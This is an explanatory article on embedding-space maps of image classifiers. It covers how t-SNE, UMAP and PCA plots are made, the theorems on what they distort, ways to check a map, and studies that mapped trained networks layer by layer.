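# Interpreting Image Classifiers by Mapping Their Inputs in Embedding Space

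## What an embedding map of images is

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "zebra" or "fireboat". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable settings called weights. Training tunes the weights until the network's answers match the labels on a large set of example pictures. Before the network outputs a class, it turns the picture into a list of numbers, often thousands of them. To make an embedding map, software places many of these lists on a plane, keeping similar lists close together as far as possible, and draws each original image at its list's position. The result looks like a collage, with boats in one region and dogs in another.

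Researchers make these maps because a classifier's accuracy, a single percentage, doesn't show which images the network treats as similar or which kinds it tends to get wrong. The embeddings are also hard to interpret directly, because the individual numbers in them may not mean anything to a person. With a map, people can at least look for patterns by eye. How much the map explains depends on what the positions represent, which depends on how the classifier works internally.

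### The two parts of a classifier

*A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a recognition model as a feature extractor followed by a classifier head. The extractor, which contains nearly all of the network, turns an image's pixels into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Every layer produces such a list, but embeddings usually come from the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores.

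The head is much simpler. For each class, it has one weight for every number in the embedding. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. The result, w_c · h + b_c, is the logit, or raw score, for class c. Here h is the embedding, w_c is the list of weights for the class and b_c is the constant. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes each logit geometrically as an inner product between the embedding and a class vector. It measures how far the embedding extends in that class's direction. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest logit.

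*DeCAF* (Donahue, Jia and colleagues, 2013) used a network with eight layers. An image enters as 224 by 224 coloured pixels and passes through five convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture, and then through three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. The eighth layer produces scores for 1,000 classes, and the seventh is the penultimate layer.

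### Making a map

The computer scientist Karpathy put an instructive example online, with its data, in *t-SNE visualization of CNN codes*. The map existed by January 2015, when the essay *Visualizing Representations* cited it as a beautiful example of the technique.

The maker of a map first chooses the images. Karpathy used the 50,000 validation images from the 2012 ImageNet challenge, a contest in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Validation images are labelled pictures held back from training. Donahue and colleagues had already mapped the same set, which they chose to avoid the effects of overfitting, since their network might have fitted the training images too closely. The choice of images also limits what a map can show. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) notes that its own maps contain only what occurs in the sampled data. If a collection has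 no zebras standing next to people, the map can't reveal problems with such images.

The next choice is which layer to take the embeddings from. Donahue and colleagues projected embeddings from two depths of one network and coloured each point by its image's broad category. Embeddings from the sixth layer formed clear groups by meaning, but those from the first pooling layer, near the pixels, did not. Karpathy used the seventh layer, fc7, which has 4,096 numbers per image. The penultimate layer also has a practical advantage. Only one layer of multiplying and adding separates it from the logits, so anyone with the weights can calculate exactly how an embedding leads to a score. Doing this from an earlier layer requires an approximation.

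Recording the embeddings just means running every image through the network and saving the numbers, about 205 million of them in Karpathy's case. Donahue and colleagues warped each image to 256 by 256 pixels and fed the network only the central 224 by 224, which leaves out almost a quarter of the area. With that kind of preparation, a thumbnail of the whole photograph can mislead a reader, because it shows things at the edges that had no influence on the image's position.

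Then a projection assigns each embedding a position in two dimensions. Common methods are PCA, which keeps the directions of greatest spread, and t-SNE and UMAP, which try to keep near neighbours close together. Karpathy used a faster version of t-SNE from *Barnes-Hut-SNE* (van der Maaten, 2013). Ordinary t-SNE compares every pair of images, so its running time grows with the square of the number of images, and 50,000 images make about 1.25 billion pairs. The faster version computes similarities for only a small share of the pairs and approximates the forces that move points on the plane, so its running time grows only a little faster than the number of images. Karpathy calls the two-dimensional positions an "embedding" and the 4,096 numbers a "CNN code", but here, as elsewhere, "embedding" means the full list of numbers.

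Last, the software draws the thumbnails. Donahue and colleagues had plotted coloured points, and they remarked that 1,000 classes are hard to show that way. *Visualizing Representations* calls a t-SNE plot essentially useless if the viewer cannot inspect the items behind the points. The axes of such a plot have no meaning, only closeness does, so a viewer who cannot see the items learns little from it. Thumbnails solve this, but they take up space. Karpathy's largest picture measures 6,000 by 6,000 pixels. If 50,000 images shared it equally, each would get a square about 27 pixels wide.

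Karpathy published two layouts. One puts each image where t-SNE placed it, which keeps the gaps and the crowding visible. The other fills every cell of a grid with the nearest available image. The grid is easier to browse, but it is square and the cloud of points is roughly round, so the corners are stretched and over-represented. The area that a kind of image covers in the grid is therefore a poor guide to how many of those images there are.

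Another version of the grid adds what Karpathy calls seams, which are coloured edges between neighbouring thumbnails. The colour shows the distance between the two images' full 4,096-number embeddings (the square root of the summed squared differences), with black for close and bright red for far apart. Seams take little computation and reveal where the grid has placed images with distant embeddings side by side. They cannot reveal the opposite error, where two images with nearly identical embeddings end up far apart on the grid, because only neighbouring thumbnails share an edge.

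Interactive tools help with that. Smilkov, Reif and colleagues (2016) presented *Embedding Projector*, a web application that offers PCA and t-SNE in two or three dimensions and can show the images themselves as labels. Users can click a point to see its nearest neighbours and their distances, or isolate a group of points and project it again. Newer tools mostly add scale and context. Ren, Hohman and colleagues (2025) describe *Embedding Atlas*, an Apple program that labels clusters automatically, links the map to charts of other data about each item, and draws up to four million points smoothly on a laptop chip. They measured drawing speed and compared its features with those of other tools, but left for later study whether it helps users reach sounder conclusions.

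### Distances on the map, directions in the classifier

Suppose a network's embeddings had only two numbers each, so we could plot them exactly, without projection. The network separates cats from dogs by a score, the cat logit minus the dog logit, and a positive score means "cat". The final-layer weights for this score are (0, 1), so the score equals the second number.

| Embedding | Score | Answer | Distance from (10, 0.2) |
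|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0.2) | 0.2 | cat | 0 |
| (10, −0.2) | −0.2 | dog | 0.4 |
| (−10, 0.2) | 0.2 | cat | 20 |

The points (10, 0.2) and (10, −0.2) nearly overlap on the plot, but the classifier gives them opposite labels. The point (−10, 0.2) is fifty times as far from (10, 0.2) and gets exactly the same score as it. Horizontal position dominates the plot but has no effect on the label. A better projection would not help, because these points are already two-dimensional and are plotted without one. The mismatch arises because the map shows distances, while the final layer responds only to particular directions.

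Embeddings that are truly close still get similar scores, because their scores can never differ by more than the distance between them times the length of the weight vector. In the example, softmax turns 0.2 and −0.2 into cat probabilities of about 55 and 45 per cent. The labels differ because the two embeddings lie on opposite sides of the boundary, but the classifier's confidence is low for both. Embeddings that are far apart may have very different scores or identical ones.

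Full-sized networks have the same structure. For a final layer without constants, Beggas (2026), in *The Geometry of Multiclass Classification*, writes the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of classes c and j as (w_c − w_j) · h. The relative probability of two classes therefore depends only on the embedding's extent along the difference between their weight vectors, so embeddings that lie far apart can yield identical probabilities. Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, point out that a layer with K inputs and a smaller number M of outputs has a null space of K − M dimensions, along which the input can move any distance without changing any output. With an embedding of 4,096 numbers and 1,000 classes, at least 3,096 independent directions change no logit. Cook and colleagues give the example of a very noisy image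 that their network does not distinguish from the clean original.

The directions that don't affect the logits can still hold information about the image. Wang and colleagues took a large ImageNet classifier and scored images only by the angle between the embedding and the directions that do affect the logits. Given one ImageNet photograph and one picture of a texture, this score ranks the pair correctly about 95% of the time. A projection that works from distances also uses the directions that don't affect the logits, so a cluster may be isolated on the map because of differences that have no effect on the classifier's output.

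In one special case, the class with the highest logit is always the class with the nearest average embedding. This happens when each class's weight vector equals its average embedding times a positive factor shared by all classes, and the averages all have the same length. Beggas derives this rule for a final layer without constants. Papyan, Han and Donoho had documented networks that approach such an arrangement, known as neural collapse, near the end of training. Beggas does not claim that a given network reaches it, but one can easily check by counting how often the nearest class average matches the classifier's answer.

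A user can also choose an axis deliberately. The Embedding Projector lets a user enter two searches, averages the embeddings that match each one, and uses the difference between the two averages as an axis, which therefore reflects the user's categories. Someone who has the final-layer weights can instead use w_c − w_j, so that position along the axis tracks the classifier's score for class c relative to its score for class j.

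### Three questions for a map

People look at embedding maps with different questions in mind, and a map is not equally good at all of them.

An embedding map is best suited to showing what the network treats as similar, but the viewer has to work out why. If fifty photographs of boats on blue water lie together, the thumbnails do not show whether the network grouped them by the boats, the water or the colour. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* acknowledges that Karpathy's map helps people infer which features a network responds to, and proposes replacing the photographs with synthetic images to make those features explicit.

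An embedding map shows how an image relates to other images, but not which parts of the image led the classifier to its answer. To study that, researchers use attribution methods, which divide the credit for an output among pixels, regions or internal units. A saliency map, for example, is a heat map over one image that highlights the pixels credited with the output. Wan and colleagues distinguish methods that record associations from methods that intervene. An ordinary embedding map only records associations, whereas an intervention changes an input or an internal activation to test whether it causes the output. For example, a researcher could paint over the water in an image and check whether the classifier still answers "fireboat".

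Many users mainly want to know where the classifier fails. For this they need the images' correct labels as well as their positions, and they need slices, which are sets of images that share something a person can name, such as "zebras with people". In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) call a slice a "blindspot" if a classifier does significantly worse on it than on the rest of the data. They mention skin-cancer classifiers that sometimes rely on the ink marks dermatologists draw around lesions, and so perform differently on images with and without the marks.

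A group of errors does not by itself show that a classifier has a blindspot. Plumb and colleagues imagine a classifier that is right on 90 per cent of images of zebras with people. If a search for errors returned only the other 10 per cent, the classifier's accuracy on the whole slice would look like zero. Model failure in the demanding sense therefore requires a slice on which the classifier does markedly worse than elsewhere, and still does so on fresh, correctly labelled images.

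A suspicious cluster may reflect a failure of the classifier, but the main alternative explanation is that it is an artefact of the projection, the choice of images or the training recipe. The review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025) warns against over-interpreting spurious patterns that projection methods produce, and recommends that visible clusters be verifiable by other means.

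Artefacts of the training recipe often come from data augmentation, which means cropping, flipping, recolouring or otherwise changing training images to get more varied examples. Donahue and colleagues copied a network that had been trained on images with randomly shifted colours to make its answers less sensitive to lighting. They left out the colour shifts, and their error rate was 2.2 percentage points higher. They thought the omission probably explained much of the gap. Shifting colours can improve a classifier and also move differently tinted pictures closer together in its embeddings. Red and blue cars mixed together on the map would then be a result of the training recipe, not evidence that the classifier gets cars wrong.

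## Theory: what projection keeps and loses

Any projection to two dimensions discards most of the information in the embeddings, and PCA, t-SNE and UMAP differ in what they discard. Mathematicians have proved a good deal about t-SNE in particular, and their results help viewers judge which features of a map to trust.

These theorems concern only the projection. They take the embeddings as given and don't involve labels or logits, so they apply equally to other data, such as measurements of blood cells. They can show that a gap on the map is unreliable, but not that the classifier handles the images on either side of it badly.

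### PCA

Principal component analysis first subtracts the average embedding m from every embedding h. It then finds the direction u₁ along which the centred embeddings vary most, and the direction u₂ along which they vary most among those at right angles to u₁. An image's position on the map is (u₁ · (h − m), u₂ · (h − m)). Each axis is a fixed weighted sum of the embedding's numbers. Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren (2020) say in *t-viSNE* that this direct relationship makes linear methods easier to understand than nonlinear ones.

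PCA drops directions, which can shorten the distance between two images but never lengthen it. Images that lie far apart on a PCA map are therefore at least that far apart in the full space, but images that lie close together on the map may also be far apart in the full space. Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, plot 1,000 points that form ten equally spaced clusters. The ten centres differ equally along nine independent directions, and a flat map can show only two, so PCA keeps only about two ninths of the variance between the centres. The clusters overlap on the PCA map, while t-SNE separates them.

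### t-SNE

van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, replaced distances with affinities, which are numbers that express how strongly two points count as neighbours. The affinity of image j for image i is

p(j|i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²)

where d_ij is the distance between the two embeddings and the sum runs over every image k other than i. The numerator is a bell curve centred on image i, and the denominator makes the affinities of image i add up to one.

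The width σ_i differs from image to image. The user chooses one perplexity for all images, and the program searches for the σ_i that gives each image that perplexity. Perplexity is 2^H, where H = −Σ_j p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i) is the entropy of the image's affinities. If an image's affinity were spread evenly over only 30 others, its perplexity would be 30, so perplexity works as an effective number of neighbours. Typical values run from 5 to 50. The curves are wider for images in sparser regions, so a t-SNE map is a poor guide to density. Averaging the two directions and dividing by the number of images n gives one affinity per pair, p_ij = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n.

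On the map, t-SNE measures affinity with a different curve. If D_ij is the distance between two points on the plane, then

q_ij = (1 + D_ij²)⁻¹ / Σ_{k≠l} (1 + D_kl²)⁻¹

This curve has a heavier tail than the bell curve, meaning that it falls off more slowly. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose it to deal with what they call the crowding problem. In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be the same distance from one another, but on a plane only three can. A flat map therefore has too little room for all the images that lie at a moderate distance from a given one. For a pair to get a hundredth of the weight of two coinciding points, it must sit 2.1 units apart with a bell curve, exp(−D²), but 9.9 units apart with the heavy-tailed curve. This extra distance can open gaps between groups, and some of the white space on a t-SNE map comes from this choice of curve.

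The program looks for positions that minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch between two sets of probabilities:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij)

Each term carries the factor p_ij, so the penalty is high for separating true neighbours and low for placing points that are not neighbours side by side. No formula gives the best positions, so the program starts from a small random cloud of points and moves them step by step, pulling together pairs whose map affinity is too low and pushing apart pairs whose map affinity is too high. For the first few hundred steps it usually multiplies every p_ij by a constant, often 12, which pulls each cluster together early. Most of the theorems about t-SNE depend on this stage, known as early exaggeration.

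### UMAP

UMAP starts from a neighbour graph. For each image it finds the k images with the nearest embeddings, 15 by default, and sets the similarity of all the others to zero. A neighbour j of image i gets the similarity

μ(i→j) = exp(−(d_ij − d_i1) / σ_i)

where d_i1 is the distance from image i to its nearest neighbour. The nearest neighbour therefore always scores 1. UMAP picks σ_i so that the k similarities add up to log₂ k, and then merges the two directions into one number, μ_ij = μ(i→j) + μ(j→i) − μ(i→j)μ(j→i). On the plane it uses a similarity ν_ij that falls with distance along a curve much like t-SNE's. Its published objective is

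−Σ [μ_ij log ν_ij + (1 − μ_ij) log(1 − ν_ij)]

which is smallest when every ν_ij equals μ_ij. The first part pulls neighbours together. The second pushes pairs apart, with a weight close to 1 for almost every pair.

Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, showed that UMAP minimises a different loss from the stated one. To save time, the program samples pairs instead of computing the push between all of them. It draws neighbour pairs at random in proportion to their similarity, pulls each pair together, and pushes one of the two away from a few randomly drawn images, five by default. Damrich and Hamprecht found that, on average, this sampling gives the pull its intended weight but gives the push a weight of (g_i + g_j)m / 2n instead of 1 − μ_ij, where g_i is the sum of image i's similarities, m is the number of random images and n is the size of the dataset. On data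 from worm cells, the intended push weight averaged 0.9999, while the largest actual weight was 0.0043.

This weak push changes the best value of ν_ij from μ_ij to μ_ij / (μ_ij + w), where w is the actual weight of the push. For 50,000 images and default settings, w is about 0.0004. A neighbour with a similarity of only 0.1 then has a target of 0.996, almost the same as the nearest neighbour's. UMAP thus reproduces which images are neighbours but largely loses how near they are. Damrich and Hamprecht tested this by inverting the weights so that the most distant of the k neighbours counted most, and the map of the worm cells changed little.

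They also gave UMAP 1,000 points spread evenly over a flat ring, which needed no reduction, and used the correct layout as the starting position. UMAP still thinned the ring almost to a line, so thin strands on a UMAP map may be artefacts.

### What the guarantees cover

The positive results are about clusters. In *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) proved that if the data are well clustered, early exaggeration shrinks each cluster on the map exponentially fast to a small ball. Their proof did not rule out two balls landing in the same place, but they argued that this is extremely unlikely from a random start.

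Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, closed the gap by tracking the centres of the clusters as well. They define a full visualisation as a map on which any two points of a cluster are at most half as far apart as either is from any point outside it. Their condition on the data has two parts:

- Within a cluster, squared distances concentrate around a typical value b. None is much smaller than b, and each point has just over half of its cluster within squared distance b.
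- Between two clusters, every squared distance is at least (1 + γ log n) times the larger of the two values of b, where γ also sets how tightly the distances within clusters must concentrate.

If no cluster is too small, t-SNE with early exaggeration then produces a full visualisation with high probability.

Under this condition, t-SNE can bring out clusters whose centres are much closer together than the clusters are wide. For round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, each with a radius of about d^(1/2), Arora and colleagues require the centres to be only about d^(1/4) apart, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 4,096 dimensions, the size of Karpathy's embeddings, the radius is about 64 and the required separation is about 8.

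Ordinary maps do not quite meet the conditions of these proofs. The proofs use an exaggeration factor that grows with the number of points, whereas standard programs fix it. Linderman and Steinerberger estimate that their result covers the standard settings up to roughly 20,000 points, after which the shrinking slows. Karpathy's map had 50,000 points. Arora and colleagues analyse the layout at the end of early exaggeration, but later steps changed it considerably in Li and Mossel's experiments. The proofs make it reasonable to expect strong clusters to show up, but they do not guarantee that a particular map is accurate.

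They also only go from clusters in the data to clusters on the map, while a person looking at a map needs to infer clusters in the data from clusters on the map.

### One plot, many datasets

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that the reverse inference fails for the strength of clustering, which they measure with the silhouette score. For one point, let a be its average distance to the other points in its cluster and b its average distance to the points of the nearest other cluster. The point's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), and a dataset's score is the average over all its points. Scores run from −1 to 1, and zero means the clusters are hardly separated. For any clustered dataset and any fraction, however small, there is an "impostor" dataset whose silhouette score is that fraction of the original's but which has the same possible t-SNE plots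 at every perplexity.

The proof rests on a short calculation. Add a constant C to the squared distance between every pair of different points. Each exponential in the formula for p(j|i) becomes

exp(−(d_ij² + C) / 2σ_i²) = exp(−C / 2σ_i²) · exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²)

The factor exp(−C / 2σ_i²) is the same for every j and appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. For any given σ_i, the affinities and their perplexity stay the same, so the search arrives at the same σ_i as before. All the p_ij are therefore unchanged. Since t-SNE uses nothing else about the data, it minimises the same function and can converge to the same layouts.

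Points with the new distances exist. We can construct them by adding one coordinate per point, equal to √(C/2) for that point and zero for all the others. Any two points then differ in two of the new coordinates, which adds C/2 + C/2 = C to their squared distance.

Suppose the squared distance is 1 between points in the same cluster and 4 between points in two different clusters, and we add 100 to both distances.

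| | Original | After adding 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance within a cluster | 1 | 101 |
| Squared distance between clusters | 4 | 104 |
| Distance within a cluster | 1 | 10.05 |
| Distance between clusters | 2 | 10.20 |
| Affinity within ÷ affinity between, at σ = 1 | 4.48 | 4.48 |
| Silhouette score | 0.5 | 0.015 |

In the original data, points in different clusters are twice as far apart as points in the same cluster. After the shift, the difference is only about 1.5 per cent, yet the plot is identical.

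Random noise has nearly the same effect as extra coordinates of this kind, which may look contrived. Independent noise spread over thousands of dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. Bergam and colleagues sampled two Gaussian clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the dimension grew, the distances became more alike, but the t-SNE plot hardly changed. They acknowledge that this can be useful because it lets t-SNE filter out noise. This property helps t-SNE recover a faint grouping, but it also makes the groups look widely separated.

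The two groups in the shifted data are still real in the sense that each point's nearest neighbours all belong to its own cluster. Adding a constant to every squared distance doesn't change which of two distances is larger, so each point keeps the same nearest neighbours in the same order. A viewer can correctly conclude that there are two groups, but has no basis for concluding from the gap that they are far apart. This also explains how Linderman and Steinerberger could infer the number of clusters in the data from the number on the map, given a strong enough exaggeration. They define a cluster by its affinities, which the shift doesn't change.

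In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business and found that misinterpretation was common. They say a typical mistake is to treat the distance between two clusters on a map as a measure of their similarity.

UMAP is nearly, but not exactly, immune to the same shift. Its formula subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbour, so a constant would cancel exactly if it were added to the distances themselves rather than to their squares. When Bergam and colleagues ran UMAP on real single-cell data and on an impostor made for t-SNE, the two plots were similar except for the positions of the clusters.

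### Small changes, large effects

The same calculation shows the opposite failure, where almost identical data give different plots. Shrinking all distances by a common factor also leaves t-SNE unchanged, because each σ_i shrinks with them. We can therefore start with any two datasets of equal size that have completely different plots, shrink both until all their squared distances are tiny, and then add 1 to each squared distance. Neither step changes the plots, but every pair of points in both datasets is now almost exactly one unit apart, so the two datasets are nearly indistinguishable by distance. Bergam and colleagues produced a variety of plots from 200 equidistant points by changing the squared distances by no more than about one per cent.

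Adding a single point to a dataset can hide its clusters in a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clear groups. When they added one point at the overall average, the groups disappeared. In 2,000 dimensions, if each coordinate has a variance of one, a point lies about 45 units from the centre of its cluster but about 63 from a typical other member. A point in the middle is therefore the nearest neighbour of nearly every other point, and it absorbs affinity that would otherwise hold each cluster together. The extra point barely changed the PCA plot, and it changed the UMAP plot less than the t-SNE plot.

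The proof of this effect covers only a perplexity of 1, where all of a point's affinity goes to its nearest neighbour. The evidence for ordinary perplexities is experimental. For a collection of 2,225 news articles, for example, 220 deliberately placed points could halve the plot's silhouette score. An ordinary collection of photographs has no deliberately placed points, so this result is best read as a worst case. Still, a plot without visible clusters is only weak evidence that the embeddings have none.

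t-SNE can also understate how extreme an outlier is. Bergam and colleagues measure this extremeness by dividing the width of the empty strip between the outlier and all the other points by the diameter of those other points, or by 1 if that diameter is less than 1. They proved that for large datasets this ratio cannot exceed about 3.27 on any finished t-SNE map, no matter how extreme the outlier is in the data. In their experiments, it seldom exceeded 0.2.

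The cause is that each image's own affinities must add up to one, however remote the image is, so its pairs always hold at least 1/(2n) of the total affinity. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose this because an outlier's position would otherwise hardly affect the objective and would be poorly determined. But a very remote point on the map would have almost no affinity with any other point, and this mismatch pulls it back in. In a sample of 5,050 financial records that included 50 fraudulent ones, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart. UMAP tended to place outliers even deeper inside clusters than t-SNE did. On an embedding map of photographs, a picture unlike any other may therefore sit at the edge of an ordinary group.

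### Limits on any flat map

*Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) studies limits that apply to every possible mapping method. It treats the data as a graph that joins each point to its neighbours. The map must place neighbours closer than some distance r and all other pairs at least αr apart. A value of α below 1 allows some overlap between the distances for the two kinds of pair. For the vast majority of graphs on n points, the number of dimensions needed grows in proportion to log n, even if the map may use an unusual geometry, so no fixed number of dimensions, including two, is enough for datasets of every size. Graphs with planted clusters usually have the same problem unless the points within each cluster are almost all neighbours of one another.

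Snoeck and colleagues point out that this does not conflict with the guarantee of Arora and colleagues, which concerns whole clusters, whereas their own result concerns the neighbourhoods of individual points. A map can put all the boats together and still get the neighbours of each boat wrong.

It is less clear what the theorem implies for a particular map. In most graphs on n points, about half of all pairs are neighbours, so these graphs are very different from one that joins each photograph to its 15 closest matches. Snoeck and colleagues also give a bound for random graphs in which every point has the same small number of neighbours. For 50,000 points with 15 neighbours each and α = 1, the bound is just under two dimensions, so it does not exclude a faithful flat map at that size. The bound is strong evidence about what happens as datasets grow, but measuring the errors directly is a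 better way to assess one map of one collection.

t-SNE has a further difficulty, because its objective does not always favour informative maps. Li and Mossel considered points drawn at random from a high-dimensional sphere, which are all nearly equidistant, and used the same σ for every point. They proved that the best possible t-SNE layout puts almost all of the points in one tiny ball. One possibility they raise is that t-SNE works in practice partly because it stops at a good local solution and never reaches the best one.

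t-SNE may have a great many local solutions. In *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy*, Haridas and Murray (2026) construct infinitely many distinct layouts in which the forces balance for data that are symmetric around a centre, though their main result relies on two unproved conjectures. Some of these layouts show clusters that the data do not contain. They also observe, as Yang and colleagues did in 2021, that a layout with a lower objective value can show the clusters less well.

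### Checking a map

The order of neighbours can be intact even where distances mislead, so the most direct check on a suspicious group is to take one of its images and look at the 10 or 20 nearest images in the full embedding space. If most come from the same group on the map, the projection did not invent the grouping. It helps to print the distances too, because a little noise could reverse the order when they are close. In the shifted example, neighbours are at 10.05 and non-neighbours at 10.20. A silhouette score for the group, computed from the full embeddings, shows whether the gap on the map corresponds to a real separation. Distance still does not measure the classifier's answer, which depends on direction.

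Neighbourhood-preservation scores extend the comparison to every image. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues use the Jaccard distance between an image's neighbour list in the full space and its list on the map. This distance is one minus the number of neighbours the lists share divided by the number that appear in either list. If two lists of ten share six images, they contain 14 different images, and the distance is 1 − 6/14, or about 0.57. Two older scores, trustworthiness and continuity, separate the kinds of error. Trustworthiness is lower when images are neighbours only on the map, and continuity is lower when neighbours in the full space are no longer neighbours on the map.

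Chatzimparmpas and colleagues warn that a single score for a whole map hides where it is good and where it is bad, so it is more useful to colour each thumbnail by its own score. These scores compare only the membership or order of neighbour lists, so a map can score well even if it exaggerates every gap. The same plot would get the same score whether it was compared with the original data or the impostor.

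Repeating the projection with a new random seed or perplexity tests a different source of error. The seed changes the starting positions, and the perplexity changes how many neighbours count. In Linderman and Steinerberger's experiments, default t-SNE tangled points along a simple line because the random start had interlocked parts of the line that later steps could not separate. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, an interactive guide to common misreadings, works through similar simple cases. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues list among its lessons that clusters can appear even when the input is random.

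A group that appears across several seeds and perplexities between 5 and 50 is less likely to be an accident of one run. This stability does not show that the group is well separated, since the impostor's plots are stable whenever the original's are. van der Maaten and Hinton saw little harm in running t-SNE several times and keeping the best map. Given what Haridas and Murray found, the lowest objective value is a poor way to choose that map, and reporting how the runs differ is safer.

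A PCA map beside the nonlinear one helps with some of the remaining weaknesses. PCA can't make a gap wider than it is in the embedding space, it tends to keep extreme outliers visible, and a single point near the center barely affects it. If two groups are far apart on both maps, the separation is real. Overlap on the PCA map is weak evidence that the groups overlap in the embedding space, because PCA may have dropped the directions that separate them.

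A second method does not always provide an independent check. Linderman and Steinerberger showed that t-SNE under early exaggeration behaves much like spectral clustering, a standard technique that finds groups from a matrix of similarities. These two methods may therefore agree only because they perform much the same calculation.

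## Observation: what maps of trained classifiers have shown

Theorems set limits on what a projection can preserve, but they don't show what a real network has learned. Researchers have studied that by mapping trained networks. Nobody knows in advance what such a map should show, so the main way to check a reading of it is to measure the same thing in a different way. In several studies, the second measurement led researchers to revise their first reading.

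### Following images through the layers

Hoyt and Owen (2021), in *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, mapped the same test images at successive layers. One of their networks, which had 177 layers, classified images from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing in ten classes. Trousers formed a separate group by layer 17. Sandals separated from the other footwear by layer 69, and sneakers from ankle boots by layer 101. Shirts, pullovers, coats and other upper-body clothing stayed mixed until almost the last layer. The network classified 987 of 1,000 trousers correctly but only 768 of 1,000 shirts, which is consistent with the shirts' late separation.

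Up to layer 49, bags formed two widely separated groups, one of purses with handles standing clear of the bag and the other of clutches and satchels. The groups touched by about layer 91 and looked like a single group by layer 163 or 173. The network still classified 983 of 1,000 bags correctly. Training only rewards it for telling bags from other things, regardless of the kind of bag.

Hoyt and Owen then checked this with a linear method. For each class, they found the direction along which its embeddings vary most and drew a histogram of the images' positions along it. At the last layer, the histogram for bags still had two humps, nearly touching, and the images at its two ends were plainly different kinds of bag. The t-SNE map had therefore exaggerated the loss of this distinction. For sandals, the t-SNE maps had not shown two clear groups, but the histograms at intermediate layers had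 two humps, with flat sandals at one end and high-heeled ones at the other.

A second network classified images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. At layer 30, the classes still overlapped a lot on the map. But Hoyt and Owen trained a linear classifier on that layer's embeddings, and it was almost as accurate on test images as one trained on the final layers. So classes that overlap on a map can be easy to separate in the full embedding space.

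### Linear views and tours

Li, Zhao and Scheidegger (2020), in *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour*, argue that linear projections are better suited than nonlinear ones to studying a classifier's behaviour. The Grand Tour is an animation that slowly rotates the data in the full space and shows a flat projection from each angle. They base their argument mainly on data-visual correspondence, the principle that the size of a change on the screen should reflect the size of the change in the data.

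A small network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, learned most digits early in its 99 epochs, or passes through the training images. It began to recognise 1 only at epoch 14 and 7 only at epoch 21. These changes are hard to find on t-SNE and UMAP maps of consecutive epochs because all the points move, including those for the other eight digits. In a fixed linear view, the ones move at epoch 14 and the sevens at epoch 21.

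The reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose the network gives an image the probabilities p_1, …, p_10, and the viewer places a marker v_k on the screen for each class k. The image then appears at

p_1 v_1 + p_2 v_2 + … + p_10 v_10

so it moves only if its own probabilities change. Its position also has a meaning. An image split evenly between two classes appears halfway between their markers, and one split evenly among three appears at the centre of the triangle they form.

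With this view, Li, Zhao and Scheidegger distinguished two patterns of confusion on Fashion-MNIST. Images of sandals, sneakers and ankle boots lay mostly along the edges of their triangle, so the network was usually splitting its probability between two classes. Pullovers, coats and shirts also filled the interior, which indicates that the network split its probability among all three. UMAP isolated the three kinds of footwear but did not show this difference. A two-dimensional view of ten probabilities can still put different mixtures in the same place, so a viewer needs more than one angle.

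But the examples were favourable to the method. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger point out that a plain chart of the errors for each class also shows that 1 and 7 were learned late, and they found the views of confused classes partly by dragging the markers by hand. When Hoyt and Owen tried random tours, they saw ten comet-shaped groups pointing away from a shared centre but could say little about how the groups were related. Tours planned around particular pairs of classes were more informative. A tour seems to work best for someone who already has a question about specific classes.

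Large networks are harder to view this way, because one layer may produce hundreds of thousands of numbers per image and a few linear directions may capture little of the variation. In *Comparing Deep Neural Nets with UMAP Tour*, Li and Scheidegger (2021) therefore used UMAP to reduce each layer to 15 dimensions and toured the result. For one layer of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, UMAP's loss fell sharply between two and four dimensions and kept falling until about eight, which gives some idea of how much a flat map leaves out.

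Two networks can be compared by finding the rotation Q that minimises ‖XQ − Y‖², the sum of the squared distances between each image's positions in the two networks. A layer of GoogLeNet and a layer of ResNet-50 had a similarity of 0.810, where 1 means a perfect match after rotation and uniform rescaling. Images of dogs, food and vehicles lay in corresponding places. Electronics, buildings and clothing formed one cluster in GoogLeNet but were spread out in ResNet-50, a difference that could not be seen from the score alone.

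Li and Scheidegger also followed photographs of animals with people through GoogLeNet. Dogs with people moved towards the other dogs in the later layers. Fish held by people stayed apart from the other fish until the linear layer that produces the class scores moved them closer. Someone looking only at a map of the penultimate layer could easily mistake the separate group for a failure.

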